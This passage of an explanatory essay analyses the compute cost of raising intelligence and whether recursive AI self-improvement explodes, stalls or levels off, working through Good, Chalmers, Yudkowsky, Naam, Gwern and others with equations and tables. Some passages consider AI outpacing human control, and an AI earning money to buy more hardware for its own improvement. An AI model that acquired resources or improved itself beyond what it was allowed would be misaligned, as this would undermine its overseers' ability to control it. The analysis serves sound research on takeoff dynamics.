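# How much computing power an increase in intelligence needs, and whether self-improving AI can keep up with the cost

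## What does it mean to say that intelligence costs computing power?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce the next. When an AI system designs a successor that is a better designer than itself, the successor's greater skill helps it build a third system. But the earlier systems have already made the easy improvements, so the next gain of the same size may need ten times as much computing power as the last. Whether progress then speeds up, stays steady or dies away depends on how fast the systems' ability to do research grows compared with the computing power needed for the next improvement.

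Some version of this loop already operates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites reports from AI companies that AI speeds up their research. But according to the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a larger gain in one generation of systems need not shorten the wait for the next, and diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and the growing resources needed to check each new system could all slow growth.

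### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an explosive outcome in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

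At most, this shows that intelligence keeps rising if every machine can design a better one. It doesn't establish how large each step is, how long it takes or how much computing power it needs. Intelligence could rise at every step and still never pass a fixed limit. A machine may also be able to design its successor but lack the hardware to build it.

Good had a view about cost but offered little argument for it. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of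 a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If his guess is right, nearly all the expense comes from reaching the human level, and the first steps beyond it, which an intelligence explosion needs to be cheap, add little. In a note, Good considered the possibility that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as large firms and countries do, but he bet against it.

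In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further a system improves when it puts its gains in thinking power back into improving itself. He illustrated the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. The Chicago pile ran at k = 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output, because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a feedback loop thus depends on its generation time, the time each cycle takes, as well as on the gain per cycle.

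Yudkowsky called the scenario in which k is below one for AI an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, most interesting tasks in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only something like the logarithm of w. He contrasted this with a "combustion", in which k is slightly above one and growth is roughly exponential, like that of the world economy, and with an outright explosion.

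### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the premise that Good's argument depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Formally, let G measure some capacity, such as programming ability, and let a system's G′ be the highest G that it can build into another system. The thesis holds if, whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than one. If the thesis holds, that system can build one with at least δ times its own G, and after n generations G has grown at least δⁿ-fold. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

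Without the thesis, gains can shrink with each generation. Chalmers imagined a ten per cent gain that leads to a five per cent gain in the next generation, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never take the total more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he doubted they would set in soon. He argued that even among humans, modest differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who produced the computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. This suggests that talent matters, but it doesn't show much about whether the hundredth discovery in a field is as easy as the first.

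In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it, because a teacher who is ten per cent better does not obviously train pupils who teach ten per cent better. If AI design differs from teaching in this respect, the difference must come from facts about AI design.

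The need for computing power is hard to place in Chalmers's scheme. He counted resource limits among the circumstances that might keep a system from using a capacity it has, but admitted in a note that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry. If a successor needs a million times more computing power than exists, its designer can be described as lacking the capacity to build it or as having the capacity but being unable to use it. The choice of description doesn't affect the course of growth, which depends on whether each system can create a proportionately better one with the resources within reach. Chalmers expected foreseeable supplies of energy to last for many generations of AI, but the number of generations depends on how steeply the required computing power rises from one to the next.

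### Computing power and its uses

Compute is short for computing power, and researchers usually measure it in arithmetic operations. They measure a training run by the total operations it takes, and a stock of chips by the operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses such stocks as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

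Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making a final model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, including trial runs at various sizes and models the developer never releases. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or the developer's own researchers.

The final training run, which people usually have in mind when they ask what a model cost, is a small part of the cost of development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, roughly ten per cent of it on final runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 per cent. The shares of operations performed would be somewhat different from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips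 idle more often than final runs do. Still, most of the spending at the frontier goes to finding out what works. A rival who already knows can repeat the result for a fraction of the price, but a self-improving AI at the frontier can't save money this way because it has nobody to copy.

Inference compute has a special role in the self-improvement loop because it runs the AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the effective number of researchers as the quantity of inference compute multiplied by a power of the AI's capability. More chips can run more copies of the AI, and each copy of a more capable model contributes more. The same chips can also train the next system or test ideas for it.

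Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when that requirement halves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as the reduction in training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the increase in capability from a fixed amount of training compute. Running a model, known as inference, can also come to require less compute, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes this saving from the saving in training. More efficient training lets a developer make a more capable system with the chips it has, while more efficient inference lets it run more copies of a system at the same level.

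Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adopts a recent estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips for nine months would still quadruple its effective compute for training. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers need compute to make these gains, because they must run experiments to develop and validate new algorithms.

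*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several weaknesses of effective compute, which combines hardware and software into one number. The measure does not distinguish calculations that many chips can share from calculations that must happen one after another. It also misses that an algorithm may help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. And progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible. This last weakness matters most for self-improvement, which depends more on reaching new levels of intelligence than on reaching old ones with less compute. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a workable simplification that leading AI companies also rely on in their planning.

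### Two kinds of cost curve

The cost curve C(I) gives the total effective compute needed to reach intelligence level I on a stated scale. Because the curve is measured in effective compute, a better algorithm increases the effective compute available from the same hardware without changing the curve.

Writers on the subject mostly assume that the computing power needed, C, grows either polynomially or exponentially with intelligence, I. If the growth is polynomial, such as C = I^k, doubling intelligence multiplies the computing power needed by 2^k. The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth in a model of self-improvement. If the growth is exponential, such as C = e^(cI), each fixed step in intelligence multiplies the computing power needed by a fixed factor. The last column below uses a factor of ten per step, so c is about 2.3.

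| Intelligence level I | C = I | C = I² | C = I³ | C = 10^I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 100,000,000 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios within a column are meaningful. Going from level 4 to level 8 multiplies the computing power needed by two, four or eight under the polynomial curves and by ten thousand under the exponential one. Under the cubic curve, going from level 1 to level 2 takes eight times the computing power, but going from level 7 to level 8 takes only about 1.5 times as much. Under the exponential curve, every level needs ten times as much as the one before. These comparisons assume a scale on which "level 8" has a definite meaning, and, as Chalmers noted of his own argument, changing to a logarithmic scale can reverse the conclusion.

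### The possible courses of growth

A growth rate in what follows is a relative one, the percentage by which a level rises per unit of time. Five courses are possible:

- Saturating growth approaches a ceiling and never passes it.
- Stalling growth has a growth rate that falls towards zero, even though the level may keep rising slowly without any ceiling, as when it gains the same amount every year.
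- Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so that the level doubles at equal intervals.
- Growth faster than exponential has a rising growth rate, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the last.
- Singular growth is the extreme case of this: it would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held to the end.

Exponential growth can be slow or fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew at two per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. For this reason, most writers reserve "intelligence explosion" for something faster. If the growth rate of AI progress rises while human labour and physical compute stay fixed, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If better software alone drives the acceleration, it is usually called a software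 intelligence explosion.

Faster-than-exponential growth need not be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, though in common models it is. If the level, A, grows at a rate proportional to A², and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, the next six weeks, and the whole infinite series fits into a year. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, the growth rate also rises without limit, but Ord shows that the level stays finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, but a singular model can still accurately describe a period of rapid growth until something outside the model takes over. As a cautionary example of how such a period can end, Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 that fitted the history of world population and in which it reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United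 Nations projected that world population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Which course AI will take depends on both the cost curve and research output, R(I), which is the progress per unit of time that AI of level I produces, measured in the same units as the cost curve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* traces AI's contribution to research to two sources: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Both can rise as AI improves. Suppose the next step in intelligence requires ten times as much progress as the last. If the system taking that step produces progress ten times as fast as its predecessor, the step takes as long as the one before. If it is only twice as fast, the step takes five times as long.

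## What happens if the cost of intelligence grows polynomially?

If the computing power C needed to reach intelligence I grows polynomially, as C = I^k, each doubling of intelligence takes 2^k times as much computing power as the doubling before it. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Naam argued that even polynomial growth is enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. He was answering the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines smarter than people would build still smarter ones, each in less time than the last. Naam objected that most real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In computational chemistry, for example, even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to N² for a problem of size N, and he supposed that designing intelligence might be similar.

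### Naam's argument and Baumbart's spreadsheet

In the first version of the post, Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He took the argument further in a second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, had modelled an AI's intelligence over time in a spreadsheet, under various assumptions about difficulty. Baumbart defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumed that an entity of level 1 can create one of level 2. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, level 2 is four times as hard to develop as level 1. Intelligence in the spreadsheet levelled off unless difficulty grew linearly with intelligence,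 or very close to linearly.

A simple model fits these definitions and also reproduces the figures in the later version of Naam's post. Suppose that an entity of level I does an amount of work proportional to I in each period, and that it spends one period building its successor from nothing. Building level J takes J^k units of work. Since level 1 can build level 2 in one period, a period of work at level 1 must be worth 2^k units, and a period at level I must be worth 2^k·I. Setting J^k equal to 2^k·I gives the level of each generation in terms of the last:

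I(n+1) = 2·I(n)^(1/k)

If k is 1, intelligence doubles every generation forever. If k is 2, the successive levels of intelligence are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4. For any k above 1, intelligence approaches a ceiling of 2^(k/(k−1)), at which a system can only build another as intelligent as itself.

Naam's figure of 70 per cent does not fit this model. It assumes that level 1 can build only level 1, in which case a level-2 system could build level √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But on that assumption the human team, at level 1, could never have built the level-2 system that the example starts with. If the team can build level 2, the level-2 system can build level 2.83, which is 41 per cent above its own level. Gwern's more basic objection to the 70 per cent figure is that an AI can always copy itself easily and so "design" a successor exactly as intelligent as it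 is.

In the corrected version of Naam's post, the first AI designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that successor designs one only 19 per cent more intelligent. The gains keep shrinking, so intelligence levels off at 4, double its starting value of 2. Naam still concludes that there is no takeoff, but the argument has changed considerably. Each system now improves on its predecessor, so the case against an explosion depends entirely on the ceiling.

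The ceiling depends heavily on k. It is 2.83 if k is 3, 4 if k is 2, 8 if k is 1.5, 64 if k is 1.2 and 2,048 if k is 1.1. These figures are multiples of the ability of the entire team that built the first AI. Naam put that team at tens or hundreds of thousands of people, counting everyone who contributed to the hardware. A ceiling of 64 times such a team's ability would hardly be a limit in practice.

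Gwern made a similar complaint about Naam's remark that his figures fell short of "escape velocity". Neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to rise for ever. They were concerned that it would pass the human level and leave people unable to control events. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam had the same disagreement with the journalist George Dvorsky. Both agreed that AI smarter than people is possible. Naam objected that being twice as smart as a human does not let a machine make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming it would, only that intelligence might reach a very high level in a short time.

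### When each design builds on the last

The ceiling comes from the assumption that every generation is built from scratch. With k = 2, building a level 4 system takes 16 units of work, which is all a level 4 system can do in one period, so it can only build a system no more advanced than itself. If each generation had ten periods to work in, the ceiling would be 40.

In practice, AI developers keep the code, the data and the experimental results of earlier projects. The table below shows how much this matters when k is 2. In both columns the human team builds a first AI of level 2, and each AI then works for one period on its successor. The columns differ only in whether each AI must redo the earlier work or can add to it.

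| Periods of work | Each generation starts from nothing | Each generation adds to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 17.8 |

In the right-hand column, intelligence keeps rising without limit, by a little under two levels per period. Its percentage growth slows, since a gain of two levels is a 50% increase at level 4 but only 2% at level 100.

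Real projects fall between the two columns. Developers often train a new model from scratch, so they lose the operations from the last training run but keep most of what they learned from their experiments. If a share s of all earlier work carries over from each generation to the next, the ceiling for k = 2 is 4/(1 − s). It is 40 if nine-tenths of the work carries over and 400 if 99 per cent does, and it disappears only if all of it does. Final training runs are a small part of frontier developers' spending on research compute, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for them.

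The cumulative case is easier to analyse if improvement is continuous. Let the machines stay fixed and let research output be proportional to intelligence, so that a system of level I adds I units of progress per unit of time. The total needed for level I is I^k, which rises at a rate of k·I^(k−1) times dI/dt. Setting this equal to I gives:

dI/dt = I^(2−k)/k

Intelligence grows exponentially if k is 1, roughly as the square of time if k is 1.5, in a straight line if k is 2, and roughly as the square root of time if k is 3. It has no ceiling in any of these cases or for any higher value of k. Ord tabulates even more extreme cases, including one where the speed of improvement falls as the 999th power of the level already reached. The level still passes every finite value eventually, though it grows only as about the thousandth root of time.

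Growth without a ceiling can still be very slow. If one time unit is the time a level-1 system takes to do one unit of work, then with k = 2, going from level 1 to level 10 takes 18 time units and going from level 1 to level 100 takes 198. With k = 3, they take about 150 and 15,000. For every k above 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, which makes this a stall. On these assumptions, Naam was right that there would be no explosion, but his ceiling disappears if all the earlier work carries over, and it is far higher than he calculated if only a small share is lost at each generation.

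### The threshold for acceleration

So far, we have assumed that research output is proportional to intelligence. Suppose instead that it grows as I^m. When intelligence doubles, the system makes progress 2^m times as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^k times as much progress as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(k−m) times as long as the one before. Doublings take longer and longer if m is less than k, come at equal intervals if m equals k, and get faster only if m is greater than k.

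The equation for continuous improvement gives the same answer. With output I^m, it becomes dI/dt = I^(m−k+1)/k, so the relative growth rate is I^(m−k)/k, which rises with I only if m exceeds k. The next table shows the results for k = 2, in the same time units as before.

| Doubling | Progress needed | Time if m = 1 | Time if m = 2 | Time if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.39 | 1 |
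| Level 2 to 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Level 4 to 8 | 48 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

The cost curve is the same throughout, with each doubling of intelligence needing four times as much progress as the last. With m = 1, output doubles each time, so each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before. With m = 3, output rises eightfold, so each takes half as long. The times in the last column never total more than two units, however many doublings there are, so growth there is singular. This agrees with Ord's analysis of growth that depends on a power of the current level, in which any power above one leads to infinity at a finite date. Here the power is m − k + 1, which is above one exactly when m is greater than k.

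*Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that predates Naam's posts, described a version of this threshold in words. It sorts the possible improvements to an AI's software into tiers, with the best value for effort first, so that each tier doubles the software's quality. If each tier is about twice as difficult as the one before, the doubling time stays constant. If difficulty more than doubles, growth is slower than exponential, and if it less than doubles, growth is faster. This is the case m = 1, in which a system twice as good works twice as fast.

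Growth exactly at the threshold can be slow. In the essay's example, an AI matches the combined ability of all the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research. At first it adds one year's worth of human research per year to the existing 80, an increase of about 1.3 per cent. If growth stayed at that rate, the quality of its software would take more than half a century to double.

Baumbart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a system of level 2 does twice as much research as a system of level 1, and m is 1. On this scale, whether growth accelerates depends only on k, and the threshold is k = 1. That is why Naam could say that anything much harder than linear rules out a takeoff. On a scale that measures something else, such as test scores, output might rise much faster or more slowly than intelligence. Chalmers's example of Turing, whose modest advantage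 in ability led to a far more important design, is in effect an argument that m is large. If m is large, a high k is not an obstacle by itself. Naam's argument also needs a reason to think that k is above 1 on Baumbart's scale, and he offered the N² figure only as an analogy.

Naam had one piece of evidence from technology. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This loop resembles self-improvement, yet the doubling time of chip performance stayed roughly constant. Taken alone, a constant doubling time would put chip design right at the threshold, but *Why AI may not foom* points out that research budgets in the semiconductor industry also grew greatly, though not as fast as chip speeds. If keeping the doubling time steady required both better tools and rising budgets, then on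 a fixed budget each doubling would have taken longer than the last. The example therefore supports Naam's view that improvement gets harder faster than better tools can compensate, at least for chips. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people still did much of the design work at Intel and better processors did not make them smarter.

### More machines and more copies

Gwern's main objection to the second post is that Naam held resources fixed. That assumption might fit an AI permanently confined to one computer, but Gwern doubted that an AI unable to get more hardware could be very intelligent. Large technology companies already control millions of processor cores, and computing resources could grow thousands or millions of times before reaching any known limit. Gwern also pointed out that the same diminishing returns can be described either as smaller gains in each generation from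 a fixed amount of computation, or as more computation needed for each doubling of intelligence. The second description gives no reason to expect a ceiling, because a system that needs more computation may be able to obtain it.

Naam had acknowledged part of this, noting that the spreadsheet left out general hardware improvements over time, though he said it included any hardware the AI might design for itself.

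Suppose output is H times I^m, where H is the number of machines. A single thousandfold increase in H makes progress a thousand times as fast at every level of intelligence, but the ratio between the times of successive doublings stays the same. If H instead keeps doubling at regular intervals, intelligence eventually doubles as often as the hardware when k = 2 and m = 1, and half as often when k = 3 and m = 1. Steady doubling of hardware can thus turn a stall into exponential growth in intelligence, but the rate of that growth depends on how fast the hardware supply grows.

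Acceleration requires the AI to increase the supply of hardware as well. If the number of machines grows as I^h, output grows as I^(m+h), and progress accelerates only if m + h is greater than k. *Why AI may not foom* describes a loop in which an AI that is four times as smart earns four times as much money and spends it on hardware. Hardware then grows in proportion to intelligence, so h = 1. In the case k = 2, m = 1, this makes m + h equal to k, which is not quite enough for acceleration.

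The novelist William Hertling, replying to Naam in 2014, accepted that the first AI of human ability would be far less capable than the tens of thousands of scientists who built it. But he expected computing power to keep doubling every 18 months. An AI that needs 10,000 computers at first would then need only about 100 after ten years and one after twenty, so 10,000 computers could by then run 10,000 copies, or one AI at up to 10,000 times the speed. Hertling compared this with chess, where there are perhaps a few thousand very strong human players but millions of computers that can run the best programs, so machines have far more total playing capacity than people.

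In the model, extra copies act like extra machines, since they raise total output without raising the intelligence of any one system. Ten thousand copies may produce less than ten thousand times the progress. Ord notes that economic models of research usually allow for this, because people who work on a subject at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number of copies that fit on the same hardware may also change as intelligence rises. If a more intelligent system takes more computing power to run, fewer copies fit and m is lower, but m is higher if better designs also need less computing power to run.

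Hertling still agreed with Naam that intelligence would not rise very fast, partly because testing improvements takes time. Suppose the first AI wants to try 1,000 ideas, each of which needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. An AI that already occupies 10,000 computers has little room to run these tests in parallel. Running them one after another would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, for a single round of improvement. But this delay would shrink as hardware improved. By Hertling's figures, the same 10,000 computers could run a hundred tests at once after ten years, and the whole round would take five days, provided that later systems needed no more computation than the first.

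## What happens if the cost of intelligence grows exponentially?

If the computing power C needed for intelligence I grows exponentially, as C = e^(cI), each equal step up in intelligence multiplies C by the same factor. People usually state this assumption in its equivalent form, that intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of computing power. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", by which he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute.

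Altman wrote that spending brings continuous and predictable gains no matter how large it gets, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He thought the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario starts from nearly the same assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines that engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but that millions of them achieve only logarithmically more than one. Faster chips then accomplish so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories. The disagreement is about how much each increase in intelligence is worth. Investors will pay for a step that costs ten times as much as the last if it is worth twenty times as much, but they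 will soon stop if it is worth only twice as much. Altman gave no evidence for his claim about value, and his company depends on investors who believe it. As evidence of falling costs, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price of model output between early 2023 and mid-2024, but that is the price of using existing capabilities and is weak evidence about the cost of reaching new ones.

### The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis

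The pseudonymous writer DragonGod named the pessimistic view in *The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis and Its Bearing on Succession Induced Foom* (2022). "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. The hypothesis is that the resources used to raise intelligence, including intelligence itself, bring sublinear returns, so doubling the resources less than doubles the result.

DragonGod imagines a chain of AIs, each building the next, and scores them on a scale where equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. For a fast takeoff, successive generations must take less time to build or bring larger gains in capability. If intelligence is hard to increase, DragonGod expects generations to take longer and bring smaller gains. An early generation might take one month and a later one six, while the gain per generation might shrink from 50 points to 20. AI would still become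 vastly superhuman, but getting there from the human level would take longer than the last stretch up to the human level.

DragonGod presents this as a strong intuition and admits to having no proof. The predictions also require more than sublinear returns. If the compute needed (C) grows with intelligence (I) as C = I^1.5, and research output is proportional to intelligence, doubling the compute multiplies intelligence by only about 1.6, yet the number of points gained per year keeps rising. For the yearly gains to shrink, the exponent has to be above 2 or the compute needed has to grow exponentially with intelligence.

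### Growth as the logarithm of time

Suppose again that the machines stay fixed and that an AI of level I produces I units of progress per unit of time. The total needed for level I is now e^(cI), which rises at a rate of c·e^(cI) times dI/dt. Setting this equal to I gives:

dI/dt = I / (c·e^(cI))

The numerator grows in proportion to intelligence while the denominator grows exponentially, so improvement soon becomes very slow. Over a long time t, total progress is only a little more than proportional to t. Intelligence is the logarithm of that total, so it rises roughly as (ln t)/c. Ord lists a slightly simpler case, in which the speed of improvement falls as e^(−A) and the level A also grows as the logarithm of time.

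Suppose each level needs ten times as much compute as the last, so that C = 10^I. Going from level 1 to level 2 takes 100 − 10 = 90 units of progress. If output stays at its starting value of 1 throughout the step, this takes 90 units of time. The next step needs 900 units of progress at an output of 2, so it takes 450 units of time. The two after that take 3,000 and 22,500. If the unit of time is a day, the four steps last about three months, fifteen months, eight years and 62 years. If output rises during each step, they take about 55, 340, 2,460 and 19,300 days, but each step still takes several times as long as the one before.

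With exponential growth, a thousand times as many machines make the AI only about three levels more advanced at any later date than it would otherwise be. Going from level 1 to level 10 takes about a billion units of time, compared with 18 under the quadratic curve in the previous section.

Even so, there is no ceiling if the AI keeps all its earlier returns and reinvests them. Starting from 1,000 units of work and using natural logarithms, its return per round rises from 6.908 to about 9.1 after a thousand rounds and never stops rising. Yudkowsky's fizzle argument suggests a ceiling because it adds only the latest return to the original amount of work w and discards the earlier ones. The returns are then log(w) at first, log(w + log(w)) after one reinvestment and so on, which converge very quickly. For the same 1,000 units, they are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Naam's ceiling also comes from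 discarding earlier work.

### When research output multiplies too

The stall depends on assuming that output is proportional to intelligence. An AI of level 5 then does five times as much research as one of level 1, but its next step needs ten thousand times as much computing power. If each level instead multiplies output, progress may not stall. The table uses the same cost curve, C = 10^I, and shows how long each step takes under four assumptions about output. It again holds output at its starting value during each step.

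| Step | Progress needed | Output I | Output 5^I | Output 10^I | Output 20^I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 90 | 90 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 900 | 450 | 36 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 72 | 9 | 1.125 |
| Level 4 to 5 | 90,000 | 22,500 | 144 | 9 | 0.56 |

If output is 5^I, each step takes twice as long as the one before. If it is 10^I, every step takes nine units of time, so intelligence rises linearly while the effective compute behind it grows exponentially. If it is 20^I, each step takes half as long as the last, and the infinite series of steps ends within nine units. Exponential cost therefore doesn't imply a stall by itself. The outcome depends on whether cost or output multiplies faster from one level to the next.

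*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) generalizes this rule. It compares how fast better AI raises research productivity with how fast further progress gets harder, both per unit of capability. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, improvements compound if the ratio of the first rate to the second is above one and die out if it is below one. In the table, the ratio is log 20/log 10, or about 1.3, in the last column and about 0.7 in the 5^I column. Burtsev counts only the part of the gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, so the ratio may still be below one if an AI has many good ideas but nobody can check them. The ratio can also change. If a line of research is nearly exhausted, difficulty rises steeply and a period of acceleration ends.

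The explosion in the last column requires development cycles shorter than any real one could be. If the unit of time is a day, the AI has reached only level 21 when less than a second remains before the explosion, and it passes through all the higher levels within that second. Suppose instead that every round of improvement takes a full day, however capable the AI is. At high levels, a day's work at output 20^I then raises the level by about 30 per cent. This is still extremely fast, but it is exponential growth and never reaches infinity. It illustrates Ord's general result that singular growth requires the generation time to fall towards zero.

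### What could make output multiply

If its hardware is fixed, an AI can reach a higher level of intelligence only through better algorithms. Under C = 10^I, each additional level requires algorithms that are ten times as efficient, and that gain can also raise research output.

Part of the effect comes from running more copies. If training and running a model both become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. Another part comes from compounding. A team that cuts the compute requirement by a tenth every month adds ten times as much effective compute per month once efficiency is ten times as high, even if its researchers are no better than before. Together, these effects would multiply output a hundredfold per level, while the compute needed rises only tenfold.

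A sceptic can reply that each further cut of a tenth is harder to achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If a cut of a tenth takes ten times as much research at each new level, the hundredfold rise in output shrinks to tenfold, which is exactly the borderline. If it takes more, or if the copies duplicate one another's work, progress stalls.

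More copies may also be a poor substitute for better researchers. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the paper's own model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become both cheaper to run and more capable, and to do so fast enough. Cheaper copies alone eventually stop helping because the tasks that AI cannot do hold back progress. Greater capability alone also fails because it spreads the same chips thinly over more tasks.

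An AI could also produce more by thinking faster, since at ten times the speed it gets through ten times as much reasoning in a day. But reasoning without new data may have sharply diminishing returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives the example of making a plan. Five minutes of thought produce a much better plan than one second, and a day produces a better one than five minutes, but a century of thinking in isolation would probably be barely better than a year. Gathering more data would usually help more. Faster thinking also doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

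Choosing better experiments could get around this limit by drawing more information from the same experimental compute. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts at choosing experiments and expresses each model's skill as a multiplier on compute. It finds that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The right-hand columns of the table assume this kind of multiplication.

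One simple way for an AI to find a good experiment is to think of many and pick the best, but this may bring diminishing returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that for many distributions of quality, the expected quality of the best of n proposals grows no faster than the logarithm of n, even if the AI always recognises the best one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten proposals is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2. The limit does not apply if a few ideas are enormously better than the rest and the AI can spot them in advance. How much more capable models help therefore depends largely on whether they produce better proposals or just more of them.

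The first attempts to compare the two multipliers found them close. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, research output has to rise by about 15 per cent per ECI point for acceleration to sustain itself, because each point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. Even a reported fourfold productivity gain from AI, which the paper considers very likely too high, implies only 9 per cent per point. That estimate leaves out gains in skill at choosing experiments, which *TasteVal* separately puts at about 15 per cent per point. But *TasteVal*'s figure applies only to the value of experiments, and it assumes that skill improves as fast in real frontier research as in the test.

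### When compute grows from outside

So far the machines have stayed fixed. In reality, AI companies keep buying more of them. If the total effective compute available grows exponentially, as C₀·e^(gt), the two cost curves give:

- exponential cost: I = I₀ + (g/c)·t, a straight line
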